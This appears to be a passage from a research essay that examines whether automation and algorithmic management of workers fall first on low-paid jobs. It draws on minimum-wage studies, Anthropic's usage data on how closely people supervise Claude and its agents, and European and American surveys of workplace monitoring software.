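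### Patents, office technology and touch screens

Higher wages may also encourage companies to invent machines. Amrita Nain and Yan Wang describe their 2025 paper, *The Minimum Wage and Labor-Saving Innovation*, in a Cato Institute brief. They counted patent applications containing words such as "automatic" and "robot" in the two years before and after each US minimum-wage increase from 1987 to 2017. Larger increases led to more of these applications from firms headquartered in the state, but not to more applications for other patents. Firms just across the state border, where the minimum wage hadn't risen, didn't file more automation patent applications.

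Nain and Wang found that small manufacturing and information firms drove the effect of a state's minimum wage on patenting. These firms are more likely to operate locally, which may explain why one state's wage affects inventors who can sell anywhere. Two years is a short time to invent something, so some firms may have just hurried to patent ideas they already had. The word "automatic" could also describe either a robotic arm or a program that writes shift schedules, and the brief doesn't separate the two.

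Dai and Qiu studied how 13 increases in state minimum wages affected information technology budgets, comparing shops, hotels and restaurants in neighboring counties across state borders. Before the increases, these businesses budgeted about 2.3% of their revenue for information technology. Afterward, that share rose by half a percentage point relative to businesses across the border, an increase of 22%. Budgets for hardware, software, services and communications all grew. The effect was stronger in industries with more low-wage or routine jobs and was concentrated in businesses whose parent companies had 50 to 499 employees.

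Dai and Qiu's data don't show what businesses bought with their software budgets, which could have been an ordering kiosk, a stock-control program or a system that cuts a waiter's shifts. The increase in hardware they could count was modest, at about two computers per business. They also cite two American studies in which companies reduced their overall capital investment after minimum-wage increases, perhaps because a business that expects lower profits has less reason to expand.

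*Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2022) found no sign that McDonald's restaurants adopted touch-screen ordering any faster where minimum wages rose (see also NPR Illinois, 2021). The paper used wage and price data from almost all of the chain's US restaurants for 2016–2020. The restaurants instead passed nearly all of the extra cost on to customers through higher prices. A chain that can do this has less need to save labor. It may also install screens on a national schedule regardless of local wages, or because customers order more when they use them.

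### Labor shortages and AI

A shortage of workers can raise labor costs even if official wage rates stay the same, because employers leave work undone or spend more on recruitment. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026), in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, used a survey of German firms to test whether such shortages encourage the use of AI. They measured a shortage by the number of vacancies a firm could not fill as planned.

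A simple comparison could mislead, because a fast-growing firm may both have many vacancies and be quick to adopt new technology. Carioli and colleagues therefore also used instrumental variables. This method uses only the part of the shortage explained by an outside factor that makes vacancies harder to fill but has no other connection to AI. They found that shortages made firms more likely to adopt AI, and to use more AI methods in more areas of the business.

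They also found that a scarcity of university-educated workers was associated with exploring and adopting AI. These workers are seldom the lowest paid, so the result gives little support to the idea that AI comes first to low-paid work. By contrast, Deng and colleagues found that German plants outside manufacturing were less likely to adopt robots if they struggled to find skilled workers. One possible reason is that a robot needs skilled people to run it, while a firm may use AI for work that graduates would have done if it could hire them.

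Carioli and colleagues studied AI in general, and neither their study nor the minimum-wage studies isolate the use of software to monitor workers, schedule shifts or issue warnings. Staff turnover, which is high in many warehouses and call centers, could also encourage employers to buy such software, but none of these studies tests whether it does.

### From the picker's wage to the picker's warning

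In most of these studies, a higher minimum wage speeds up automation. This fits the task model and counts against a simple rule that companies automate the cheapest labor first, because if low pay itself attracted automation, raising the minimum wage should slow it down.

Low-paid work could still be automated early for other reasons, such as being routine. The wage studies compare low-paid work before and after wages rise, or on two sides of a border. They don't compare a picker's job with an accountant's, so they can't show which job a company would automate first.

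They also mostly count machines that replace manual work, and these machines can lead to either fewer or more automated decisions about workers. When a robot takes over a picker's job, software no longer decides whether to warn that picker. But the remaining pickers may work alongside machines that record every movement, which makes it easier for software to judge them.

Economic theory predicts that higher wages reduce monitoring, the reverse of the robot result, because an employer who pays more has less need to watch workers closely. Researchers could test this by repeating Dai and Qiu's border comparison with separate figures for scheduling and monitoring software. If spending on robots rose while spending on monitoring fell, the wage increase would be speeding up one kind of automation and slowing another.

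Researchers could use US overtime rules to test whether supervisors' pay affects human review. Many salaried managers qualify for overtime pay only if they earn less than a legal threshold. Raising that threshold makes it more expensive for employers to have some low-level managers work long hours, without directly changing what pickers earn. Researchers could then check whether warehouses that rely on such managers start sending more warnings automatically, and whether the managers spend less time on each warning they still review.

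## Usage records: which work goes to AI and how closely people watch it

The wage studies lack data across occupations, so they can't show which kinds of work reach AI first. AI companies have such data in their logs of what customers send to their models. The Economic Index from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a detailed public analysis of these kinds of logs.

### From a conversation to an hourly wage

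The Index covers traffic from Claude.ai, a chat service that people use directly, and from the API (application programming interface), which lets businesses build Claude into their own software. API customers pay for the text the model reads and writes. For its September 2025 report, Anthropic sampled a million API records from customers who accounted for about half of API traffic. Each record holds one request and Claude's answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

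To protect users' privacy, Anthropic has Claude, rather than people, sort the records. Claude matches each one to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. Anthropic (2026) then values the task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who perform it.

The wage in these records is that of the person whose work the AI does, and the person affected by the result may earn far less. Suppose the warehouse company has Claude draft its written warnings. Claude would probably match the request to a supervisor's task, and Anthropic would value it at a supervisor's wage, which was $42 an hour in the earlier example. The records would not show that the picker receiving the warning earns $20.

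Anthropic also uses the records to score whole occupations. Automated use of a task counts in full, and collaborative use counts half. If a clerk spends half the week on letters that Claude now writes automatically and half on reports that people now write with Claude, the clerk's job scores 75%. The score measures how much of the clerk's own work AI does, so software that times the clerk's breaks wouldn't change it.

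### Well-paid work came first

Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. The average task was work that paid $47.90 an hour, down from $49.30 three months earlier, though Anthropic notes this is still above the US average. The drop is weak evidence that AI is moving into low-paid jobs, because it came mostly from programmers moving to the API and from more people asking about things like sports results and the weather, questions to which the method also assigns a wage.

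The average value of API customers' tasks has risen. Anthropic reports that in August 2025, 44% of API records matched computer and mathematical tasks and about 10% matched office and administrative tasks.

Very little of this traffic seems to involve decisions about workers. The closest category in the September 2025 report is processing business and recruitment data, at 1.9% of API use. Tasks that O*NET assigns to managers grew from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai use by February 2026, but these were tasks such as preparing investment memos and answering customers' questions. The API records also include much automated customer service, such as support for billing problems.

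Official statistics give a similar ranking of industries. In early August 2025, 9.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, up from 3.7% in fall 2023. Anthropic reports that one in four firms in the information sector reported using AI, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. Adoption was growing quickly, so these levels are out of date, and the gap between the sectors is more useful.

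The survey's wording could cause it to miss algorithmic management. A restaurant might use machine learning to cut a waiter's shifts and still answer no, because scheduling isn't obviously part of "producing goods or services". The figure is also a share of firms, so a warehouse operator with 100,000 workers counts the same as a café. Surveys of employees give much higher numbers. In 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work.

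As the simple task model predicts, the evidence on general-purpose AI contradicts the claim that low-paid settings come first. But the claim is about decisions that affect workers, and the records would contradict it directly only if they showed software deciding warnings and shifts for programmers as often as for pickers.

### What counts as automation

In the September 2025 report, 77% of API records followed automation patterns, while Claude.ai records were split almost evenly between automation and what Anthropic calls augmentation. Anthropic counts a record as automation if the user hands over a complete task, with or without sending feedback afterward. Augmentation covers learning about a subject, developing work together with Claude, and asking for comments on one's own work.

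Under this definition, "translate this document" is automation even if the user checks every line. The definition is based on how someone asks for the work, while delegation, as defined for the warehouse, depends on what happens to the answer. Suppose supervisors at three warehouses use Claude to draft warnings. One reads each draft carefully, another approves them all in ten seconds, and the third looks only at appeals. All three could send the same request and get back the same letter, so their usage records would be identical.

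The 77% figure is still informative about how businesses set up their use of AI. A company's program typically sends data through the API and passes the answer to a customer or another program. Nobody reads the answer first unless the company arranges for it.

The number is also out of date, because Anthropic found that automation in the API had "decreased sharply" by February 2026. One possible reason is that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become a large share of the traffic, and it breaks one job into many small requests. The measured share of automation also depends on which model classifies the conversations. When Anthropic sorted the August 2025 Claude.ai conversations with an older version of Claude, 45% counted as automated instead of 49%.

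### Cheaper work gets cheaper models

The price of AI does not determine which tasks businesses automate. API customers pay by length, so long tasks cost more than short ones, but programming tasks are far more common than sales tasks despite costing over 50% more. When Anthropic compared tasks within the same broad occupational group and with similar patterns of use, a 1% higher cost was associated with only 0.29% less use. At that rate, making a task 10% cheaper would increase its use by about 3%.

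This calculation doesn't include wages, so it can't test whether labor costs drive automation, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of the warning. If a drafted letter saves $7 of a supervisor's time and costs five cents to produce with Claude (an invented price), a 10% change in Claude's price is half a cent. Anthropic calls the estimate preliminary, and it compares different tasks at one date instead of following customers through a price change.

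In Anthropic's figures, higher-paid work was more likely to go to Opus, which in February 2026 was the strongest and most expensive of the three classes of Claude model. Among API customers, Opus's share of use rose by 2.8 percentage points for every additional $10 of hourly wage, so it was about 11 points higher for work that pays $60 an hour than for work that pays $20. On Claude.ai, the share rose by 1.5 points per $10.

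Lower-paid work goes to cheaper models, which is often harmless. A small model may sort addresses as well as Opus does, and low wages partly reflect how easy the tasks are. It becomes a problem when a decision looks easy and the person who bears the consequences has no say in which model is used. A warning, for example, looks easy because it consists of two numbers and a template.

A company could still have good reason to buy a better model where it wouldn't pay for human review. If wrongly dismissing a contractor costs the company $100 and the model makes that mistake in 4% of dismissals, a $6 review costs more than it saves. A stronger model that cut the error rate to 3% would save $1 per dismissal and might cost a few cents more. If companies still use weak models for such decisions, it seems more likely that nobody has measured the error rate than that they are being stingy.

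Even a strong model needs the right information, and Anthropic found signs that supplying it holds businesses back. Across tasks, 1% more input went with only 0.38% more output, so doubling the input goes with about 30% more output. A bigger obstacle may be information that is scattered across departments or exists only in employees' heads. A warning system that reads only scanner data is cheap to automate because nobody has to gather that information, but the system would miss the lift for the same reason.

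### Attention depends on the tool as well as the pay

For the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic compared work-related conversations in its chat products by the wage of the matching occupation. In the top third by wage, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in the bottom third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. People therefore seem to engage more with AI when the work is better paid.

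This gives the suspicion about oversight only a little support. A turn can be a careful correction or a request to shorten something, and a bigger job needs more turns even if nobody checks the work. The pattern in total text is also noisy. Tasks matched to pharmacists, who earn $68 an hour, used about a twentieth as much text as tasks matched to statistical assistants, who earn $24.

The product's design greatly affected how much attention people gave to similar requests. When people produced a blog post in chat, the median conversation had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, where Claude can work through a job by itself, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions gave the AI more autonomy even when the class of model was the same, so model quality doesn't fully explain the gap. Similarly, a company that buys warning software may get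 whatever level of review the vendor made easiest.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the API. A tool call is a single action by an AI agent, such as editing a file or sending an email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

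A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Claude made this judgment too, and the researchers found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Some of these errors came from text written by a person who wasn't in charge of the agent, such as a user whose message the agent was moderating. Similarly, a picker's written objection might make a case look supervised when the agent was handling the objection alone. Claude could also have missed some human review, because Anthropic can't observe reviews done later in the customer's own systems.

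Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring for the business that runs the agent, but workers can still suffer a lasting loss from an action that counts as reversible. For example, a platform can reopen a driver's account with one click, but this doesn't bring back the week of income the driver lost.

People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Yet checking should be most useful on complex work. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic's Peter McCrory says that Claude tends to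 struggle most with the most complex tasks.

In usage records from Claude Code, more experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted more. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can have it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%.

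These users are moving from approving each step to interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic reads the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but part of the increase arises because people who approve each step can simply refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The records don't show what share of Claude's mistakes either group caught.

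Less supervision can also be justified if the software makes fewer errors, because people then find fewer errors per check. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that people should instead be able to monitor and step in. This approach suits code much better than warning letters. Programmers can test code before they release it, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise. Someone also has to be available to step in. A programmer is often at the screen while Claude works, but a warehouse supervisor may be on the loading dock when the warning letters go out.

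The agent's own questions also help only if someone is there to answer them. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. An agent that drafts warnings could ask whether any equipment had been out of service last week, but the picker would benefit only if someone at the company answered.

### When waiting for a person is the main delay

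Well-paid office workers have their own reasons to check AI's work less. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

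Human review can therefore add delay as well as the expense of the reviewer's pay. If agents spend 80% of a session waiting, the same work would take a fifth of the time without the waiting. As the software gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the session. By comparison, the warehouse loses very little when a warning sits in a queue until Monday.

Employees at Anthropic still supervise AI agents. According to Wilmers and colleagues, they build tools that make the agents' work visible and monitor whole pipelines of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the software and has reorganized its work around it. But the study shows that review can become scarce in high-paid work, not only in low-paid work.

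Changes in hiring may make this worse. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. Elsewhere, people at the 58 companies interviewed for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring. If companies hire fewer junior people who could check routine output, the checking falls to higher-paid colleagues.

### Whose mistakes they are

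A programmer and a supervisor who both approve everything look the same in a table of approval rates, but their incentives differ. If Claude breaks the program, the programmer gets the complaint and usually has to repair it. Tests may reveal the error within minutes, so the programmer has both a reason to check the result and an easy way to do it, even without having looked at each step. If the software wrongly issues a picker a warning, the picker bears most of the loss and the supervisor may never learn of the mistake.

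People who use Claude for their own work choose how much of it to hand over. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 users and found that those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security. This may be because enthusiasts hand over more, and a survey of Claude users can't represent workers in general. Computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment, while transportation and food-service workers were underrepresented. These users' optimism is not evidence that pickers are content with automation that somebody else chose for them.

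Anthropic's figures cover only Claude, so they would miss much of the software that manages warehouse pickers. Some of that software is as simple as a spreadsheet rule. A large warehouse operator may also train its own model to predict who will fall behind, or buy a system built on another company's AI.

Even when a scheduling vendor builds its product on Claude, counting requests can misrepresent how many people the product affects. One request might set next week's shifts for 300 people, while fixing a single bug might take 300 tool calls and would then count 300 times as much. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many steps, such as repeated edits to files.

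## What employers and workers report about software that manages people

Surveys cover much of the management software that Anthropic's usage records miss, but their results are hard to use without knowing who answered and what counted as a yes. Estimates of the share of firms using such software in 2024 ranged from 14.5% in the European Union to 90% in the United States.

### Why the estimates run from 14.5% to 90%

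*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compares four surveys from 2024. One is the OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers on which *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) is based.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
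|---|---|---|---|
| European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks | Firms in the EU | "Machines, systems or computers" that, for example, monitor performance | 14.5% of firms |
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers in the EU | "A computer programme" that, for example, monitors the respondent's performance | 42.3% of workers |
| Eurobarometer | Workers in the EU | Algorithmic management in the respondent's workplace | 51.3% of workers |
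| OECD | Mid-level managers in six countries | Any of 15 kinds of software that fully or partly automate a manager's work | 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain; 90% in the US; 40% in Japan |

Part of the spread comes from counting firms in some surveys and workers in others. In a hypothetical country with 100 firms, ten employ 1,000 people each and ninety employ ten each. All ten large firms and five of the small ones use software to manage people. An accurate survey of firms would report 15%. If the large firms use the software on 45% of their workers and the five small firms use it on everyone, an accurate survey of workers would report 42%. An accurate survey limited to workplaces with at least 20 people would report 100%, because it would reach only the ten large firms.

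The OECD survey did have such a limit. Its managers answered for workplaces of 20 or more people, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*. Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 American workers for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*. In organizations with at least 1,000 workers, 88% of respondents were familiar with some form of electronic monitoring, compared with 43% in organizations with fewer than ten. This is consistent with the example of the warning system, whose fixed cost is easier to justify when a firm makes many similar decisions. The OECD found that managers at firms without any of these tools most often gave high cost as the reason.

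The OECD also counted a firm as an adopter if it used only one of 15 tools. A French firm that plans its shifts with software therefore counts the same as an American firm that also times its workers, analyzes their phone calls and sanctions them automatically. The OECD's *AI and work* shows the difference more clearly, with 76% of American managers reporting ten or more of the tools, while European firms most often had three to five.

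The figure is lower when the question covers only automating decisions that managers traditionally made. Desmarais (2025) reports on a study for the European Commission in which a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to do this.

Some of the disagreement between surveys is harder to explain. Denmark had the highest rate of any country in the European Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1% of workers, but its rate in the Eurobarometer was 47%, below the EU average. Bulgarian firms were slightly more likely than Belgian ones to report algorithmic management (18.5% against 16.7%), but among workers the rate was 35.6% in Bulgaria and 58.6% in Belgium. De Micheli and colleagues found no correlation between the surveys' country rankings, so comparisons between countries deserve little trust unless the gap is very large.

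Analyses of the same survey can produce different figures. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency for living and working conditions, also uses the European Working Conditions Survey. It reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates the tasks of 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. These shares add up to 47%, so they could match De Micheli and colleagues' figure of 42.3% only if hardly any employees were subject to more than one of the three. De Micheli and colleagues probably counted a wider range of answers.

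The largest recent survey of European workers is AIM-WORK, which interviewed 70,316 people across the EU by phone in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that software allocates tasks for 21% of workers, close to Eurofound's 18%, but sets working time for 24%, more than twice Eurofound's figure for hours. Workers may disagree about whether a rota counts as set by software if a manager adjusts it by hand. Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys because everybody heard the same question.

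### Automated sanctions in America and Europe

The gap between American and European firms is far too large for small differences in interpretation to explain. Stan gives these figures from the OECD survey:

| Software used to | US firms | Firms in four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
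| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |
| Rank workers on a leaderboard | About 50% | 7% |

In Japan, 1% of firms used software to sanction workers. The OECD's average across the six countries is 14%, but no country in the survey had a rate close to that. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap between the United States and Europe to regulation.

An American manager's yes is harder to interpret, because the OECD's definition covers both full and partial automation. The software might only list people to warn, or it might send the warnings itself. The share of American firms whose software punishes people without a human decision could therefore be far below 67%, though human review may be nominal at some of the others.

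American workers report less automated discipline than the managers' answers might suggest. Hertel-Fernandez asked workers who had experienced monitoring what they thought their organization used it for. 42% said protecting health and safety, the most common answer, and 31% said discipline. Since about 68% of all workers reported monitoring, roughly a fifth of all workers believe they are under monitoring that can lead to punishment. This could be consistent with the managers' figure of 67% of firms if many firms use the software on only some of their staff. Some workers may also not know why they received a warning.

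In Europe, by contrast, workers overall reported automated sanctions more often than firms did. In AIM-WORK, 7% of workers across the EU reported software that cancels shifts because of a worker's performance score, which is an automated sanction even if the firm doesn't call it one. In the four countries of the OECD survey, the rates were 16% in Spain, 11% in France, 5% in Italy and 3% in Germany, although only 4% of firms there said that they used software to sanction people.

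This could be because the few firms that use such software are large, or because managers think of a cancelled shift as scheduling. Workers could also be wrong about why they lost a shift, since an employer may send the same notification whether it needs fewer people that day or dislikes a worker's score. The questions put to American and European workers differ too much for a precise comparison, but the transatlantic gap looks much narrower in workers' answers than in managers' answers.

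### Which workers report it

Pay alone is a poor guide to which workers are managed by software. Eurofound found that algorithmic management was most common among clerical workers, technicians, and plant and machine operators. It was less common among managers and professionals, but also among service and sales workers, craft workers, and people in elementary occupations, the official category for simple manual jobs such as cleaning and farm labor. The leading sectors were finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport and storage. These include jobs that rarely pay the same, such as bank employee and truck driver.

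Researchers can use AIM-WORK to count how many of eight kinds of algorithmic management each worker reports: software that sets working time, allocates tasks, sets the pace of work, gives instructions, compares performance with benchmarks, determines rewards, assigns tasks based on customer ratings, and cancels shifts because of poor scores.

| Workers | Average number of practices |
|---|---|
| Use only mobile digital tools | 1.62 |
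| Plant and machine operators | 1.19 |
| Clerks | 1.14 |
| Service workers | 1.05 |
| All workers | 0.95 |
| Professionals | 0.91 |
| Managers | 0.90 |
| Trades workers | 0.86 |
| Elementary occupations | 0.69 |
| Use no digital tools | 0.54 |

Workers in the middle of the occupational range report the most practices. Operators, a category that includes drivers, report more than managers, which fits the suspicion about low-paid work. But people in elementary occupations report fewer than managers do.

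The device a worker uses matters more than their job title. Workers who use only mobile digital tools report three times as many algorithmic management practices as those who use no digital tools. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that employers are bringing the methods of delivery platforms into ordinary workplaces, where a phone can collect data on a worker and pass on instructions. A picker who carries only a handheld scanner would be in a similar position.

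Poorly educated workers fall into two very different groups. Half of them use either no digital tools or only mobile ones, compared with less than 10% of highly educated workers. A cleaner who works from a paper rota may have almost no contact with algorithmic management, while a courier on similar pay takes orders from a phone all day, so an average across the two groups would misrepresent both.

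A lack of devices doesn't fully explain why workers in elementary occupations have low counts. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues tested several explanations at once with a regression, which compares people who are alike in the other characteristics it includes. Among workers in the same country and type of industry with similar tools, those in elementary occupations still reported 0.57 fewer practices than service workers, a larger gap than the 0.36 in the plain averages. Perhaps much of this work is hard to count, since nothing registers how well someone has cleaned a staircase the way a scanner registers every item a picker takes from a shelf.

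The study also found only a very weak correlation between algorithmic management and income. For the number of practices, it was −0.03, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means a perfectly straight decline as income rises. That accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation between workers. For practices that evaluate people rather than direct them, the correlation was −0.05. These figures could miss part of the pattern, because the occupational averages rise and then fall instead of following a straight line. But income had no clear association with the number of practices in the regression either.

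American evidence on pay supports the same conclusion. Hertel-Fernandez found similar levels of monitoring across the range of weekly earnings. The sample of 1,273 respondents is small for comparing pay groups, however. If it were split into four equal groups, a difference of about seven percentage points between two of them could easily be chance. The survey might therefore have missed a moderate gap between the best and worst paid, though a large one would probably have shown up.

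Jobs can differ widely even when totals are similar across pay levels. In the same survey, 52% of Black workers and 46% of Hispanic workers said that software set their schedules at least some of the time, compared with 30% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez links the racial differences to workers' occupations and industries.

### The same total, different kinds of control

Most of these figures count very different practices equally. Hertel-Fernandez's total for electronic monitoring includes cameras, location tracking, productivity tracking and the monitoring of work computers and phones. A lawyer whose firm logs laptop activity therefore counts the same as a warehouse picker whose scanner times every item. In AIM-WORK, a sales manager whose bonus comes from a formula and a courier who loses a shift over a bad score each add one practice to the average.

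In *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, Mac, Yelin and colleagues used a 2022–23 survey of 4,014 Californians that asked about speed alone. Of those who had worked recently, 38% agreed that the person or business they worked for kept track of how quickly they completed their tasks. The share was 53% in manual labor and skilled trades, compared with 28% in a group that included managers, engineers and lawyers. Workers with a high-school education or less were about twice as likely to report this tracking as those with graduate degrees.

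The gap was even wider by type of employment. Speed monitoring affected 59% of people who got their work through an app and 57% of those in jobs they couldn't keep for as long as they wished, compared with 27% of people with one permanent, full-time, daytime job. Among those in insecure jobs, 42% feared losing the job if they worked too slowly or took a break. The share was 17% among those in traditional jobs.

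This is the best survey evidence here for the suspicion about low-status work, but the question didn't mention software, so a foreman with a stopwatch would count. The survey also didn't break down results by pay, although education and occupation are reasonable substitutes. De Micheli and colleagues report almost the opposite for Europe, where full-time, permanent and highly educated employees were more likely to be subject to algorithmic management. Both findings can be true if office workers have more software of every kind and manual workers have more people or machines timing them.

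Call centers combine both kinds of control. AIM-WORK allows a comparison of people who work in the call-center industry, people in any industry who sell by phone or online from a contact center, and all workers:

| Practice | Call-center industry | Contact-center salespeople | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software allocates tasks | 35% | 30% | 21% |
| Software sets the pace of work | 15% | 17% | 5% |
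| Software compares performance with benchmarks | 32% | 32% | 12% |
| Customer ratings determine tasks | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| Software cancels shifts because of poor scores | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| Average number of practices | 1.55 | 1.81 | 0.95 |

These workers are about three times as likely as the workforce as a whole to have software set their pace, but about equally likely to have it cancel their shifts. The first two columns are based on 69 and 128 respondents. With 69 people, sampling error alone could move a result of 32% by about 11 points either way, so the higher use of benchmarks is fairly secure, but the two-point difference in cancelled shifts could easily be chance. A survey of Danish union members by FEPS, a progressive policy foundation, also found algorithmic management widespread in customer service, telemarketing and warehouses.

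How workers fare seems to depend on the kind of control they are under. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues describe two common combinations in regular jobs. In the first, devices track where workers are and software directs what they do. This affects about 7% of EU workers, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, and is linked to more stress and less autonomy. In the second, software tracks computer activity and evaluates performance. This affects about 9% of workers, is most common in finance and insurance, and has no significant link to worse conditions. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the same survey to examine individual practices and found that reduced discretion was most strongly linked to software that controls how people carry out tasks and how fast. These are correlations, and the jobs may have been stressful before the software was introduced.

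The surveys also each cover a single point in time, so they can't show which workers got the software first. The 2024 shares might look the same whether algorithmic management started with couriers and reached banks later or the reverse. De Micheli and colleagues write that researchers once associated algorithmic management mainly with platform work and that it is now spreading through traditional sectors. That suggests it started early in driving and delivery, but the association may partly reflect where researchers looked first.

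### Unions and the software

The surveys offer little evidence that low-paid workers get more algorithmic management because they have no union to object. In Hertel-Fernandez's data, 85% of unionized workers reported monitoring, compared with 64% of others. AIM-WORK found a much smaller difference in the same direction, with 0.07 more practices per worker where a union is present, after accounting for firm size, sector and occupation. In California, Mac and colleagues found no difference in speed monitoring between union members and other workers.

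Unions may make workers more aware of the software rather than make it more common. When an employer has to tell a union about a new system, workers know more about it and so report more monitoring. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 65% of unionized workers also said that the technology protected health and safety, compared with 37% of non-union workers. A union might accept cameras that prevent accidents but oppose automated warnings, and a single total for monitoring would not show that difference.

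The same reasoning suggests that surveys undercount algorithmic management where workers are least informed. Hertel-Fernandez points out that workers can also suspect software that isn't there. If low-paid workers hear less about the systems that manage them, similar reported rates across pay levels could conceal heavier use among the lowest paid. None of the surveys measures how large that error is.

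### What managers say about responsibility

Managers are better placed than workers to know whether anyone checks the software, but the OECD asked them mostly about company-wide arrangements. Nearly 90% said their firms had at least one measure to govern algorithmic management. Guidelines were the most common, and other measures included risk assessments, audits, an ethics officer or board, a complaint channel and consultation with workers.

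A firm could have every item on this list and still send warnings that no person has examined, because the list doesn't include human review of decisions before they take effect. Guidelines don't give supervisors time to investigate, and audits and sample checks mostly protect future workers. The complaint channel comes closest to giving an individual worker recourse, but it might only accept reports of misconduct.

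Almost all firms that use the software have some governance measure. Even so, 28% of managers at these firms reported unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% had trouble following the software's logic, according to the OECD. A supervisor who can't tell why the software flagged a picker has little basis for overruling it. If nobody knows who is responsible for a mistaken warning, the picker's objection may pass between the supervisor, head office and the vendor without reaching anyone who can cancel it.

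Six in ten managers still said that the software had improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. This is weak evidence that the decisions are right, because a manager who never hears about the software's mistakes would be just as satisfied.

TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms claim to consult workers but mainly consult managers. In an American survey that Gallup reports, only 12% of employees said they had a lot of influence over the adoption of new technology at work, and 25% said they had some. Firms can consult workers without giving them influence, so the two results needn't conflict.

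### The missing question about review

De Micheli and colleagues conclude that most current systems assist managers instead of deciding for them. In their classification, a scheduling tool belongs in the middle category if it proposes shifts and a manager "reviews and approves" them. That category includes managers who approve shifts without really checking them, so their conclusion can't show how much oversight there is.

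The main worker surveys don't cover whether a person checks the software's results. Eurofound's three measures and AIM-WORK's eight practices describe only what software does to workers. Workers often couldn't say whether anyone checks, and some don't know that software is involved at all. De Micheli and colleagues note that many managers believe their employees are aware of it, while worker surveys suggest otherwise. A picker who thinks the supervisor counted the items by hand has no reason to ask for a check of the software.

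More specific questions could get around this. A survey could ask workers whether anyone had asked for their side before their last warning, lost shift or suspension, and whether an objection had ever changed the outcome. It could ask supervisors how many automated recommendations they had received in the past week, how many they had rejected, and how long they had spent on a typical case. Linking the answers to the affected workers' pay would test whether decisions about low-paid workers get less review.

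Such a survey would still depend on supervisors' memories, and few people would admit to approving warnings they hadn't read. It would also need to compare decisions with roughly equal stakes, since a well-paid analyst whose performance score nobody checked may have lost less than a courier whose account was closed.

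## Experiments on automated decisions and on the people who check them

Surveys of employers and workers rarely cover whether anyone checks software's decisions. Experiments can provide more direct evidence, because researchers can randomly choose who deals with the software or give reviewers cases with known mistakes.

### An AI interviewer for call-center jobs

The largest experiment in low-paid work took place in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the call-center operator Teleperformance. The applicants wanted entry-level customer-service jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month, when the country's minimum wage ranged from $125 to $260.

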